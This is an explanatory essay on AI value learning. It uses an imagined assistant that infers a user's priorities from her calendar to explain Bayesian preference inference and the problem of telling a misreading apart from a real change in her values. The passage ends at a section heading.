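# When a person rejects the values an AI has inferred: telling a misreading from a change of values

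## How a system infers a person's values, and what happens when she objects

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what a person values from evidence about her, mainly what she does and says, so that nobody has to write her values down in advance. A value here is a lasting priority that shapes her choices across many situations, such as putting her career ahead of her free time. It is broader than a preference, which ranks particular options (this meeting over that concert) and often changes faster. If the system shows her a value it has inferred, she may reject it as not hers. The system may have misread her, or it may have read her correctly and she has changed since. In both cases, her record appears to support a value that she now rejects.

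AI systems are built to learn people's values because people are bad at specifying them. Many AI systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. For chess the rule is simple: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills,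 safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes a much larger aim than inferring which routes someone prefers. A system would learn from behaviour a function that captures what humans care about, so that it could pursue those things more capably than they do. A system that only imitates people can at best match them. According to the discussion under the essay, a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do, because otherwise it will treat those mistakes as what they want.

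Nadia, an imaginary user, has an AI assistant with access to a year of her calendar. Work conflicted with a free evening 20 times that year, and she chose work 16 times. The assistant infers that she ranks her career above her free time. Some months later it shows her this conclusion, and she says, "That is not what I value."

### From sixteen evenings to a reward function

The assistant cannot get from the calendar to a value without assuming something about how values produce behaviour. That assumption is its choice model. The crudest one, on which people always pick what they value most, breaks on Nadia's calendar at once, since she went both ways. The standard repair is to let people err at random, and to make errors rarer when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this formula, here slightly simplified:

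$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c))}$$

$C$ is the set of options open to the person, and $c^*$ is the one she picks. $r$ is the reward function, so $r(c)$ is the number it assigns to option $c$. The left side is the probability that she picks $c^*$ if $r$ is her reward function and $C$ is what she has to choose from. The exponential, exp, keeps every term positive and makes the probability climb steeply with reward. Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ (beta) is the rationality parameter. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always taking the option with the highest reward. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution from physics.

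With only two options, the formula depends only on the difference in reward between them:

$$P(\text{work}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta \, [r(\text{work}) - r(\text{free})])}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and work is worth one unit more than a free evening, Nadia picks work 73% of the time. If work is worth three units more, she picks it 95% of the time.

The randomness has more than one possible explanation. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average, and a lower $\beta$ means that she settles for less. Economists usually explain the same formula by assuming that the person always picks her best option, and that her choices look random only because the observer sees less than she does. (Rawat and Rust, who explain this tradition, instead use $\beta$ for the rate at which people discount the future.) Both explanations give the same probabilities,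 but they interpret Nadia's choices differently. If career really does come first for her, her four free evenings were slips under the first explanation, but may have been exactly right under the second, perhaps because a friend had a birthday that wasn't in the calendar.

The formula runs from values to choices. The assistant needs the reverse, and gets it from Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{1}{Z} \, P(c^* \mid r, C) \, P(r)$$

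$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability that the assistant gave to reward function $r$ before it saw the choice. $P(r \mid c^*)$ is the probability it gives to $r$ afterwards. $Z$ is a normalising number that makes the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions add up to one. For a whole record, the assistant multiplies in one factor per choice:

$$P(r \mid c_1, \ldots, c_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \, P(r) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(c_t \mid r, C_t)$$

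where $c_t$ is the choice on occasion $t$, $C_t$ holds the options on that occasion, and $n$ is the number of choices, 20 for Nadia. This treats the choices as independent of one another once $r$ is given.

Suppose the assistant considers just two candidates. The career function gives work 1 and a free evening 0, and the leisure function does the opposite. The assistant starts with even odds and sets $\beta$ to 1. Each time Nadia picks work, the odds shift towards career by a factor of about 2.7 (73% divided by 27%), and each free evening shifts them back by the same factor. After she picks work sixteen times and a free evening four times, the net twelve shifts put the odds at about 163,000 to 1 in favour of career.

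That looks like near-certainty, but much of it comes from $\beta$. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the same calendar gives odds of about 3 to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both experiments and theory, that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating it from the data helps. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), methods that learn from human feedback usually use a single fixed $\beta$ to represent how noisy the feedback is overall. The paper proposes varying $\beta$ according to how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

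Real problems also have far more than two candidate reward functions. Many fit the same behaviour, and the true one cannot be recovered exactly, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

One step is still missing. The calculation so far concerns a preference, work over a free evening, while the assistant claims to have found a value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to make that step explicit. They split the reward into components, one for each value, and represent a person's priorities as the weights on those components. For Nadia:

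$$r(c) = w_{\text{career}} \, v_{\text{career}}(c) + w_{\text{free}} \, v_{\text{free}}(c)$$

Here $v_{\text{career}}(c)$ measures how far option $c$ serves her career, $v_{\text{free}}(c)$ measures how far it serves her free time, and the two $w$'s are her weights. "Nadia ranks career above free time" then means that $w_{\text{career}}$ is larger than $w_{\text{free}}$. The assistant has to correctly infer both what each option does for each value and how much each value counts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method only on simulated agents. In one test, route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's, the values were correlated with each other, which made the weights harder to learn. Nadia's weights are probably harder to learn for the same reason, since an evening of work that helps her career often helps with the rent too.

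### One reward function for the whole year

In the formula for the whole record, the choices and options have a date $t$, but the reward function $r$ does not. The assistant assumes that a single reward function accounts for the choices in all twenty conflicts, so the odds remain 163,000 to 1 whatever order the conflicts come in.

This is the normal assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write that existing alignment techniques in practice model human preferences with "a single, static reward function". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, say much the same of most alignment methods, and grant that the assumption is reasonable when a system deals with someone over a fairly short time. A year of evenings, plus the months before Nadia sees the result, is harder to call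 short. Still, the assumption is useful because it lets the system treat all twenty choices as evidence about the same values. Twenty is already a small number, and dividing the choices by season would leave even fewer for each inference.

Even models that don't assume a person chooses competently tend to assume that her values stay fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person who is still learning how to act on her preferences. Their example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before she decides that she likes thrillers most. Her early choices are poor evidence of her taste, and her later ones are better because she has become more skilled at getting what she wants. Her true reward function stays the same throughout. The earlier studies of imperfect choosers that they cite held even the person's way of choosing fixed. Carroll and colleagues, among others, have built models in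 which the reward function itself changes, but an assistant like Nadia's does not use one.

### "That is not what I value"

Some people, like Nadia, object when they see what a system has inferred about them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted with a companion chatbot for about a month. A language model then used only the chats to fill in a 57-question values survey on each person's behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own. On average, 30.1% of the answers matched exactly and 63.6% fell within one point on a six-point scale. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 chose the one from their own survey.

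One man had rated being wealthy 5 out of 6 in importance, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. He called the reasoning "super forced". Another participant cared about his country's security but had never brought it up, and the model inferred from his silence that he didn't care about it. A third objected that if she kept talking about her job, the system's picture of her would be based only on her job, which is close to Nadia's situation. Yet this participant later preferred the model's chart to her own in the blind comparison, so a person's objection to how a system portrays her doesn't necessarily mean that its picture is worse than her own.

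When the model and the person disagreed, the interviewers asked whether the gap revealed a blind spot in her self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI. They did not offer a change of values as a possible answer, which is reasonable for chats that spanned 24 days on average. Nadia's case covers a little over a year, so a change of values needs to be one of the possible answers. Yun and colleagues come close to this point when they warn against systems that observe someone during exam stress and store what they infer as a permanent trait.

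*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a two-way exchange in which the system represents a user's values and the user may "interpret, accept, revise, or reject" that representation. One natural idea is to treat a rejection as more data. Jeon and colleagues argue that almost any reaction can count as a choice among options, including pushing a robot away or switching it off. The person could have let the robot carry on, so the fact that she didn't is evidence about what she wants.

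On that approach, Nadia's sentence becomes a twenty-first observation, in which she rejected the assistant's conclusion when she could have said "yes, that's me". Suppose the assistant estimates that she would be twenty times more likely to reject it if the leisure function were hers than if the career function were. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds in favour of career fall from 163,000 to 1 to about 8,000 to 1, and the assistant keeps its conclusion. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds become 6 to 1 against career, and the assistant abandons its conclusion. Whether her objection changes the result therefore depends on a technical setting she has never heard of. Neither setting allows for the possibility that career came first for her last year and no longer does. The assistant uses one undated reward function for all twenty-one observations, so it can only treat her sentence as right or wrong about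 that function.

The two explanations call for different repairs. If the assistant misread Nadia, something in its method or data is at fault. Perhaps $\beta$ was too high, or the calendar left out something that mattered. Any other conclusions about her drawn from the same method or data are then suspect too. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study noticed that, on topics he had never discussed, the model ranked technology and mathematics high and everything else lower. Correcting a single score on his chart would not have changed that pattern.

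If Nadia's values have changed, the assistant's method may be sound. Its conclusion was true of the year it came from but is now out of date, so the assistant needs to record which year the conclusion describes and gather newer evidence. Its other conclusions from the same calendar are just as old and may need rechecking, but her objection gives no reason to think they were wrong when the assistant drew them.

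If an assistant mistakes its own misreading for a change in Nadia's values, it leaves the fault in its method uncorrected and wrongly records that she used to put her career first. The same method will probably misread her next calendar. If the assistant mistakes a real change for a misreading, it will look for a fault that doesn't exist. It might lower $\beta$ until sixteen evenings out of twenty no longer suggest that she puts her career first, and it would then learn less than it should from everything else she does.

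## Misinference and value change defined, and the cases that resemble them

Three values matter when Nadia objects: the one she held during the calendar year, the one she holds now, and the one the assistant inferred. Call them $v_{\text{then}}$, $v_{\text{now}}$ and $\hat{v}$, where each stands for whatever comes first for her when work and a free evening conflict. The definitions are short:

$$\text{misinference: } \hat{v} \neq v_{\text{then}} \qquad\qquad \text{value change: } v_{\text{then}} \neq v_{\text{now}}$$

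Nadia herself makes a third comparison, between the assistant's conclusion, $\hat{v}$, and what she cares about today, $v_{\text{now}}$. She has no particular reason to think about last year unless somebody asks her about it.

Because the definitions compare different pairs, either can hold without the other:

| Case | Then | Inferred | Now | Nadia's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | career | career | career | She was ambitious last year and still is. |
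| Misinference only | financial security | career | financial security | She worked late because overtime paid the rent, and it still does. |
| Value change only | career | career | free time | She was ambitious last year and has since come to put her free time first. |
| Both | loyalty | career | free time | She stayed late for an overstretched team. She no longer feels she owes her colleagues her evenings, and puts her free time first. |

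When an assistant has misread a person's values and those values have also changed, correcting only one of the two leaves an error. An assistant that notices only the change keeps its false record of what she valued last year. If it notices only the misreading, it will replace "career" with "loyalty" and go on planning her evenings around her colleagues.

A misreading and a change of values can also both happen without the person objecting. Suppose the assistant concluded last year that Nadia worked out of ambition, when she was working to pay the rent, and she has since become ambitious. The assistant's conclusion is now right by luck, and she will probably say "yes, that's me", so her agreement is weak evidence that its method works.

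### Dating the conclusion

Computer scientists who study how a reasoner should change its beliefs draw a similar distinction. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains that in belief revision, the world has stayed the same and the reasoner's picture of it was wrong or incomplete, while in belief update, the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* adds that revision can apply even when the world changes, as long as the truth of the statements doesn't. "The block is on the table" stops being true when someone moves the block, but "at time 0 the block is on the table" does not.

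Dating the claim also works for Nadia. "Nadia puts her career first" can become false when she changes, but "Nadia put her career first in the year of the calendar" can be false only if it was always false. An assistant that dates its conclusions can retract one after a misreading, or keep it and mark it superseded after a change.

The assistant can use dates to record its answer once it has one, but not to find the answer. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* describes a reasoner who believes that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing, then learns something that contradicts this. Either the wing has healed or it was never broken, and the new evidence alone cannot in general settle which.

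The formal methods don't settle the question either, because the choice of method determines the diagnosis. In Friedman and Halpern's analysis, revision starts from the certainty that its statements don't change their truth value, so any contradiction has to be an old mistake. Update allows for change and always explains an observation by recent changes. An assistant that uses revision will therefore attribute Nadia's objection to a misreading, while one that uses update will conclude that she changed, probably recently.

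### Which changes make the old conclusion false?

A later change of values doesn't make a dated conclusion false. Most systems store undated conclusions, though, and how a change affects those depends on the kind of change. Ammann (2023) distinguishes three kinds in *1. Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change. In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. Anna, for example, ate meat, changed her mind about the moral standing of animals, and became a vegetarian. In value development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob comes to care about compassion while still caring about courage. In value refinement, a person's existing value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people by other means.

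When one value replaces another, a conclusion about the person's values that doesn't specify a time becomes false. If Nadia now chooses free time over her career on evenings when the two conflict, "Nadia puts her career first" no longer describes her.

With development, whether the assistant's inference still holds depends on exactly what it wrote down. Suppose Nadia keeps her ambition but also comes to care about her neighbourhood, and starts spending evenings on a residents' committee. "Nadia values her career" is still true. "Nadia ranks her career above her free time" may be true as well. "Her career comes first" is false if the neighbourhood now outranks it. The assistant could have inferred any of these from the same sixteen evenings, and it would have the most to correct if it had chosen the strongest claim.

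Refinement is hard to classify because a sentence like "career comes first" can stay true while its meaning shifts. Suppose Nadia used to understand a career as promotions and now understands it as work she is proud of. Career still comes first, but she will skip a networking dinner and stay late for a project that nobody will reward. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' formula, her weights are the same, but the function that scores each option for "career" has changed. She may reject the assistant's conclusion because she understands the word in its new sense. Psychologists use the term "response shift" when someone's understanding of a question changes and makes her old and new answers hard to compare. By the definition above, this is a value change if one compares what the values require of her and not just their names.

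Ammann also gives two marks of a genuine change. First, it must make a real difference to the person's practical reasoning and behaviour. If Nadia says that free time now comes first but goes on exactly as before, saying so isn't enough. Second, it must have been possible for her to change in some other way. Otherwise, one could say that a hidden value had merely unfolded, which raises the question of whether she acquired the value or discovered it. The assistant can look for a change in her behaviour, but it is hard to see how it would check whether she could have changed differently.

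### Five look-alikes

Nadia may also reject the conclusion, or start choosing differently, even though the assistant read her correctly and her values have not changed. This can happen in at least five ways, each with a question that helps to identify it.

Suppose she learns that her firm ignores evening work when it decides promotions. She stops staying late and tells the assistant that she doesn't value late evenings. She only ever valued them as a means to her career, which still comes first. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli call this kind of shift derived. In their example, you are choosing between two lottery tickets and don't care which one you get until you learn that the left one has won. Then you care a great deal, though you wanted a winning ticket all along.

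A better test is whether the new fact, together with something she wanted all along, gives her a reason for the new choice, as it does for Nadia and the promotions. Asking only whether she learned something is not enough, because information can also change what a person fundamentally wants. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who gets a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all desire for company. The letter caused the change without giving the person a reason for it in terms of anything else they wanted.

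New circumstances can change a person's calendar in the same way new values would. If Nadia's employer starts locking the office at six, her evenings will be free whatever she cares about. One can ask whether she would go back to her old choices if the old circumstances returned. Ammann gives the extreme case of a person who acts against her values at gunpoint, and calls this "pretend" change. Such pressure can also make the original evidence unreliable. If Nadia's manager had threatened to fire anyone who left early, the sixteen evenings would be weak evidence of her priorities, and the assistant would have misread her from the start.

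Some economists would explain every supposed change of values as a change in beliefs or circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the best-known attempt, George Stigler and Gary Becker's 1977 argument that basic tastes are stable and the same for everybody. On this view, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and later gave them up wanted social distinction throughout, and only the clothes that confer it changed. If this were always true, nobody's basic values would ever change, and every objection would reflect either a misreading or a look-alike.

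Strohmaier and Messerli grant that one can usually build such a model, but they doubt that one should believe it, since the extra assumptions can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. They also point out that some causes, such as heroin, act directly on the brain, where preferences have to be stored. Ammann objects that one can always posit a deeper value that stayed fixed, and that a theory that can do this for any change explains nothing. The assistant doesn't need to settle this question. It claimed that Nadia ranks career above free time. If that ranking has reversed across her life, the claim is out of date, even if she has an underlying wish for a good life that hasn't changed.

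A want can belong to a single occasion. Nadia turns down a Thursday meeting because her sister is in town, and says that work is not what matters to her, meaning this Thursday. She might not say the same about an ordinary week. Systems can also mistake what someone does on one occasion for a trait. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One person who often confided in a companion found it had concluded that they wanted a listener more than guidance, which they denied. Another was sometimes outgoing, but the companion treated them as "introverted" in every situation. Both were disputing how broadly the companion's conclusion applied, and their complaints could be fair even if neither person had changed.

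Sometimes a person accepts that an inference is true but objects to the system using or sharing it. Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked for two remedies when an inference made them uncomfortable: correction if it was wrong, and restriction, which lets the system keep the inference but limits how it uses or shares it. Both very accurate and very inaccurate inferences could make them uncomfortable. They were also less comfortable with advertisers using inferences than with the AI platform using them, and worried that advertisers would exploit their vulnerabilities. Nadia might not want her employer's software to learn that she always gives up her evenings. The assistant can ask her whether she would still call the inference wrong if nobody could use or share it.

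She may also deny a true conclusion because it embarrasses her, perhaps because her partner is reading over her shoulder. Asking whether she would give the same answer in private can reveal embarrassment in front of other people, but not embarrassment in front of herself. A doctoral student in Yun and colleagues' study described counselling himself about his choice of a PhD, while a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through" in his chats. He later conceded that the model sometimes captured his actual stance better than his own survey answers did. Privacy wouldn't have made those answers much more accurate, since he had filled in the survey himself.

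### What a bare objection is worth

Suppose that the assistant hears "That is not what I value" and nothing else. How far should it move?

Take some starting numbers, chosen for illustration. Before Nadia speaks, the assistant gives a 20% chance to having misread her, 5% to her having changed, and 75% to its conclusion being correct and current. Treat these as exclusive, which leaves out the case where both went wrong. (If misreading and change were independent, that case would have a chance of about 1%.) If the assistant misread her, she objects with probability 0.9. If she has changed, she also objects with probability 0.9, because either way she is looking at a value that isn't hers today. If the conclusion is correct and current, she objects with probability 0.05, and the look-alikes account for that. Bayes' rule gives:

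$$P(\text{misread} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.9}{0.20 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

| Explanation | Before | Chance of objecting | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 20% | 0.9 | 69% |
| Changed | 5% | 0.9 | 17% |
| Correct and current | 75% | 0.05 | 14% |

The objection is strong evidence that something is wrong, since the chance that the conclusion still holds falls from 75% to 14%. It is no evidence at all about what is wrong. Misreading was four times as likely as change before she spoke, and it is four times as likely afterwards:

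$$\frac{P(\text{misread} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{changed} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{0.20}{0.05} \times \frac{0.9}{0.9} = 4$$

Making the look-alikes more common doesn't change the ratio. If Nadia would reject a correct and current conclusion one time in five, the three figures become 48%, 12% and 40%, and the ratio is still four. It depends entirely on the starting numbers, which are debatable. Yun and colleagues note that values stay largely stable through adulthood, which is a reason to give change a low starting probability. They add that transitions such as moving country or starting a career can reshape how people perceive their values, so 5% may be too low for someone in the middle of one.

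The 0.9 is also open to question, because people can be bad at noticing that a view isn't theirs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. When participants turned over the first page of the survey, a slip of paper came off and exposed reversed versions of two statements they had already rated. The researchers then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Participants detected only about 47% of the reversals, even counting those they said afterwards had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. People who said they held strong moral opinions did no better, and about a third of the reversals went undetected even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg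 and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment during a Swedish election, in which voters detected no more than 22% of altered answers.

People may still register some of the mismatch. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran the trick in Argentina and found that people were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change.

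These participants believed they were looking at their own answers. Nadia knows hers came from a machine, which probably makes them easier to reject. But the model in Yun and colleagues' study drew the wrong conclusion from a man's silence about his country's security, and he seemed to accept that conclusion once he had read the model's fluent explanation.

If 0.47 replaces 0.9 for both misreading and change, the figures become 61%, 15% and 24%, and the ratio between the first two is still four. To change that ratio, the assistant needs some feature of the objection that is more common after a misreading than after a change, or the other way round. Friedman and Halpern make the related point that standard revision and update assume an observation carries no information beyond its content, which is usually false. If a trekker in Nepal observes that it is raining in Boston, she has also learned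 something about television reception in Nepal. Similarly, the assistant may learn something from the form and timing of Nadia's objection, and from what accompanies it, as well as from its content.

The wording of an objection can help tell a misreading from a change of values. Suppose that people whose values have changed say "not any more" in half of their objections, while people whom the assistant misread say it in one of twenty. If the odds were 4 to 1 in favor of misreading and Nadia then says "not any more", they become 2.5 to 1 in favor of change.

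What a person says or does along with a rejection can help distinguish a misreading from a change of values. If, in one sitting, she rejects four unrelated conclusions that the assistant drew from the same calendar, a single fault in its method could explain them all, whereas a change of values would have to have happened in several parts of her life at once.

Timing matters most when the assistant has asked before. Suppose it showed Nadia the same conclusion in January and she accepted it, but she rejects it in June. If the assistant misread her, she must have let the mistake pass in January, which happens one time in ten if she rejects misreadings at the original rate of 0.9. If her values changed, they did so after January, so the conclusion was correct then and she would have accepted it 95% of the time. The odds therefore shift from 4 to 1 for misreading to about 2.4 to 1 for change.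 But if people let misreadings pass as often as Hall and colleagues' participants let reversed answers pass, the January acceptance is much weaker evidence, and misreading is still about twice as likely as change.

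## Why choices alone cannot separate the two explanations

If Nadia's objection is ambiguous, the assistant may not be able to resolve it from her calendar. More of her choices would show how often she gives up an evening for work, but the two explanations can imply the same frequency and differ only in why she does it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the general argument. Its premises are:

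1. A person's behaviour comes from two things together: her reward function, and the way she turns it into choices, including her biases and mistakes.
2. An observer sees only the behaviour.
3. For any behaviour and any reward function, some choice model connects the two.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not single out the right pair of reward function and choice model.

An observer cannot work out what someone wants from a record of her choices, however long, without also assuming something about her wants or about how she chooses.

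Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. Even then, the third premise is easy to prove, because a choice model that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour fits every reward function.

That looks like a cheat, and one would expect Occam's razor to get rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of the pair. By that measure, some absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair that fits. For Nadia's calendar they would be:

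- She wants nothing, and would fill her calendar this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants, on every occasion, exactly what she did, and always manages to do it.
- She wants, on every occasion, anything except what she did, and always fails.

Any pair that fits her behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it. These pairs are simple because they add only a line or two of code beyond that. A realistic pair seems to need much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic choice model has to include the size of that bias and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

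They prove that the absurd pairs are simple, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They only conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. But one of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If both halves of the realistic pair are reversed, the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and is bad at getting it in exactly the matching way. Her behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish even a reward function from its negative.

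Some ambiguity about reward functions is harmless, because doubling every reward changes nothing about what the person would choose. Some disappears after watching a perfect chooser in enough different environments. Ambiguity about how irrational someone is can remain, and it can be harmful. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

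Still, people constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone.

### Two years of evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann prove nothing about values that change over time, but they note that their framework covers behaviour that depends on the past, as long as the whole history counts as part of the situation. They do not extend their result to Nadia's case, but doing so takes only a short argument.

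Suppose her calendar continues for a second year. Work conflicts with a free evening another 20 times, and she now picks work 4 times instead of 16. Set $\beta$ to 1. Let $d_t$ be how much more work is worth to her than a free evening in year $t$, and let $b_t$ stand for everything else that pushes her towards work, such as habit or fear of her manager:

$$P_t(\text{work}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-[d_t + b_t])}$$

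An 80% chance of picking work requires $d_t + b_t$ to be about 1.4, and a 20% chance requires about −1.4. The calendar gives the assistant an estimate of these two sums, but no way to divide either of them into its parts. At least three stories fit:

| Story | $d_1$ | $b_1$ | $d_2$ | $b_2$ | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She put her career first, then came to put free time first. | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | Value change |
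| She always put free time first, but was afraid of her manager, who left after the first year. | −1.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 | 0 | Misinference |
| She still puts her career first, but is now too exhausted to act on it. | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | −2.8 | Neither |

Each of the forty choices has the same probability under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule, seeing them in the calendar doesn't change the odds between the explanations. A third year like the second would improve the estimate of the later sum, but the assistant still couldn't split it.

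One can do the same for any history. Suppose a person has reward function $R_1$ up to a change point $k$ and $R_2$ from then on, and turns both into behaviour through a single choice model $p$. Now define another choice model:

$$p'_t(R) = \begin{cases} p(R_1) & \text{if } t < k \\ p(R) & \text{if } t \geq k \end{cases}$$

Before the change point, $p'$ produces the behaviour that $R_1$ would have produced, whatever her reward function is; afterwards it works normally. If she has had $R_2$ all along and chooses by $p'$, her choices are exactly the same as if her reward function had changed from $R_1$ to $R_2$. In the first case, the assistant misread her values.

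Occam's razor doesn't obviously favour either explanation. Each involves a single change, and moving that change from the reward function to the choice model takes very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann come closest to this case in an appendix about manipulation. They imagine an AI that can interfere with a person, by anything from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery, after which she behaves as if she had a different reward function. She may still be fully rational and now want different things, or she may want what she always wanted but no longer be able to act on it. They give the first explanation a very low probability "under any reasonable prior", which seems right for brain surgery. But that judgement comes from the prior, not from her behaviour, and there is no equally obvious prior for a woman who has started going home at six.

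### Fixed tastes under changed conditions

The value-change explanation also conflicts with the view that basic tastes never change, which doesn't assume that anyone makes mistakes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for changes in prices or incomes, both defined very broadly.

The more good music some people hear, the more of it they want, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker say instead that the listener wants appreciation, which she produces from her time and skill. Practice increases her skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to. Because the same appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it, just as she would buy more of a good whose price fell.

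They treat heroin as the reverse case. The user wants euphoria, but the more heroin he has used, the more he needs to produce the same amount of it. If his demand for euphoria falls only slightly as its price rises, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, even though his tastes stay the same.

Nadia's second year is easy to describe this way. Suppose she took up climbing. At first she was bad at it and a free evening spent climbing gave her little pleasure, but after some months it gave her a lot. Her tastes for pleasure and success stayed the same, and only her skill changed, which the assistant cannot see in a calendar.

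Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and they want readers to judge it by how much it explains. It predicts, for example, that a tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good less than it would reduce use of a beneficially addictive one.

Strohmaier and Messerli question the claim that fixed tastes offer unmatched generality. A model that allows tastes to change can usually describe everything that a fixed-taste model can, since it can leave tastes unchanged. The case for fixed tastes therefore has to rest on simplicity, and fixed-taste models may not be simpler. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who point out that explaining every change by new information means crediting people with beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of things. This complicates the account of a person's mind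 even though it simplifies the theory of taste.

The philosopher Richard Bradley distinguishes three models in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change*. In the most restrictive model, preferences change only because a person gets new information. A broader model also lets her prior beliefs change, and the broadest lets her fundamental desires change as well. Nadia might have learned that her firm ignores evening work, lost faith in promotions without learning anything in particular, or stopped wanting a promotion so much. An assistant that uses either of the narrower models cannot conclude that she wants a promotion less, whatever she does.

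Strohmaier and Messerli's point about causes that act directly on the brain is more useful to the assistant, because they extend it from heroin to ordinary events such as growing up and pregnancy. If Nadia had a baby between the two years, the assistant would have a reason to seriously consider that her values had changed, but that reason would come from outside her record of choices. Strohmaier and Messerli warn that it is too easy to explain anything puzzling as a change of preference. They also allow that rival models may predict the same behaviour while describing the person very differently.

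### Assumptions that restore an answer

The assistant can still get an answer from the calendar if it assumes something about $d_t$ or $b_t$. For example, it could assume that whatever distorts Nadia's choices distorts them equally in both years. If $b$ is constant, the fall from 1.4 to −1.4 must come from a change in what she values, so $d$ fell by 2.8.

Assuming a constant distortion gives the size of the change in $d$ but not its starting value. If $b$ was 2.8 in both years, $d$ went from −1.4 to −4.2. In that case, the assistant misread her, because she ranked free time first in both years and it simply came to matter more. Her ranking reversed only if $b$ lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so to conclude that it did, the assistant has to assume that the distortion is small as well as constant.

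The assumption also rules out some reasonable explanations in advance, for example, that the frightening manager left or that the person is still learning how to get what she wants.

Independent knowledge of the person's circumstances would help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think the odds are against his having the tens. Or she may want to lose, to flatter him, and think from his confidence that he does have them. Her reward functions in the two cases are opposites, but she makes the same move. They note that in practice one could find out which she wants by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds.

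The equivalent for Nadia would be to check what she did with her evenings when her manager was on holiday. If she went home on time whenever he was away, fear is a good explanation for why she stayed late the rest of the year. But the assistant would need to know about the manager, which the calendar may not show. It would also have to assume that his absence changed nothing else, and he may well take his holidays in weeks when there is less work to do. Armstrong and Mindermann add that anyone who interprets another person in this way already relies on many normative assumptions.

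### As few changes as possible

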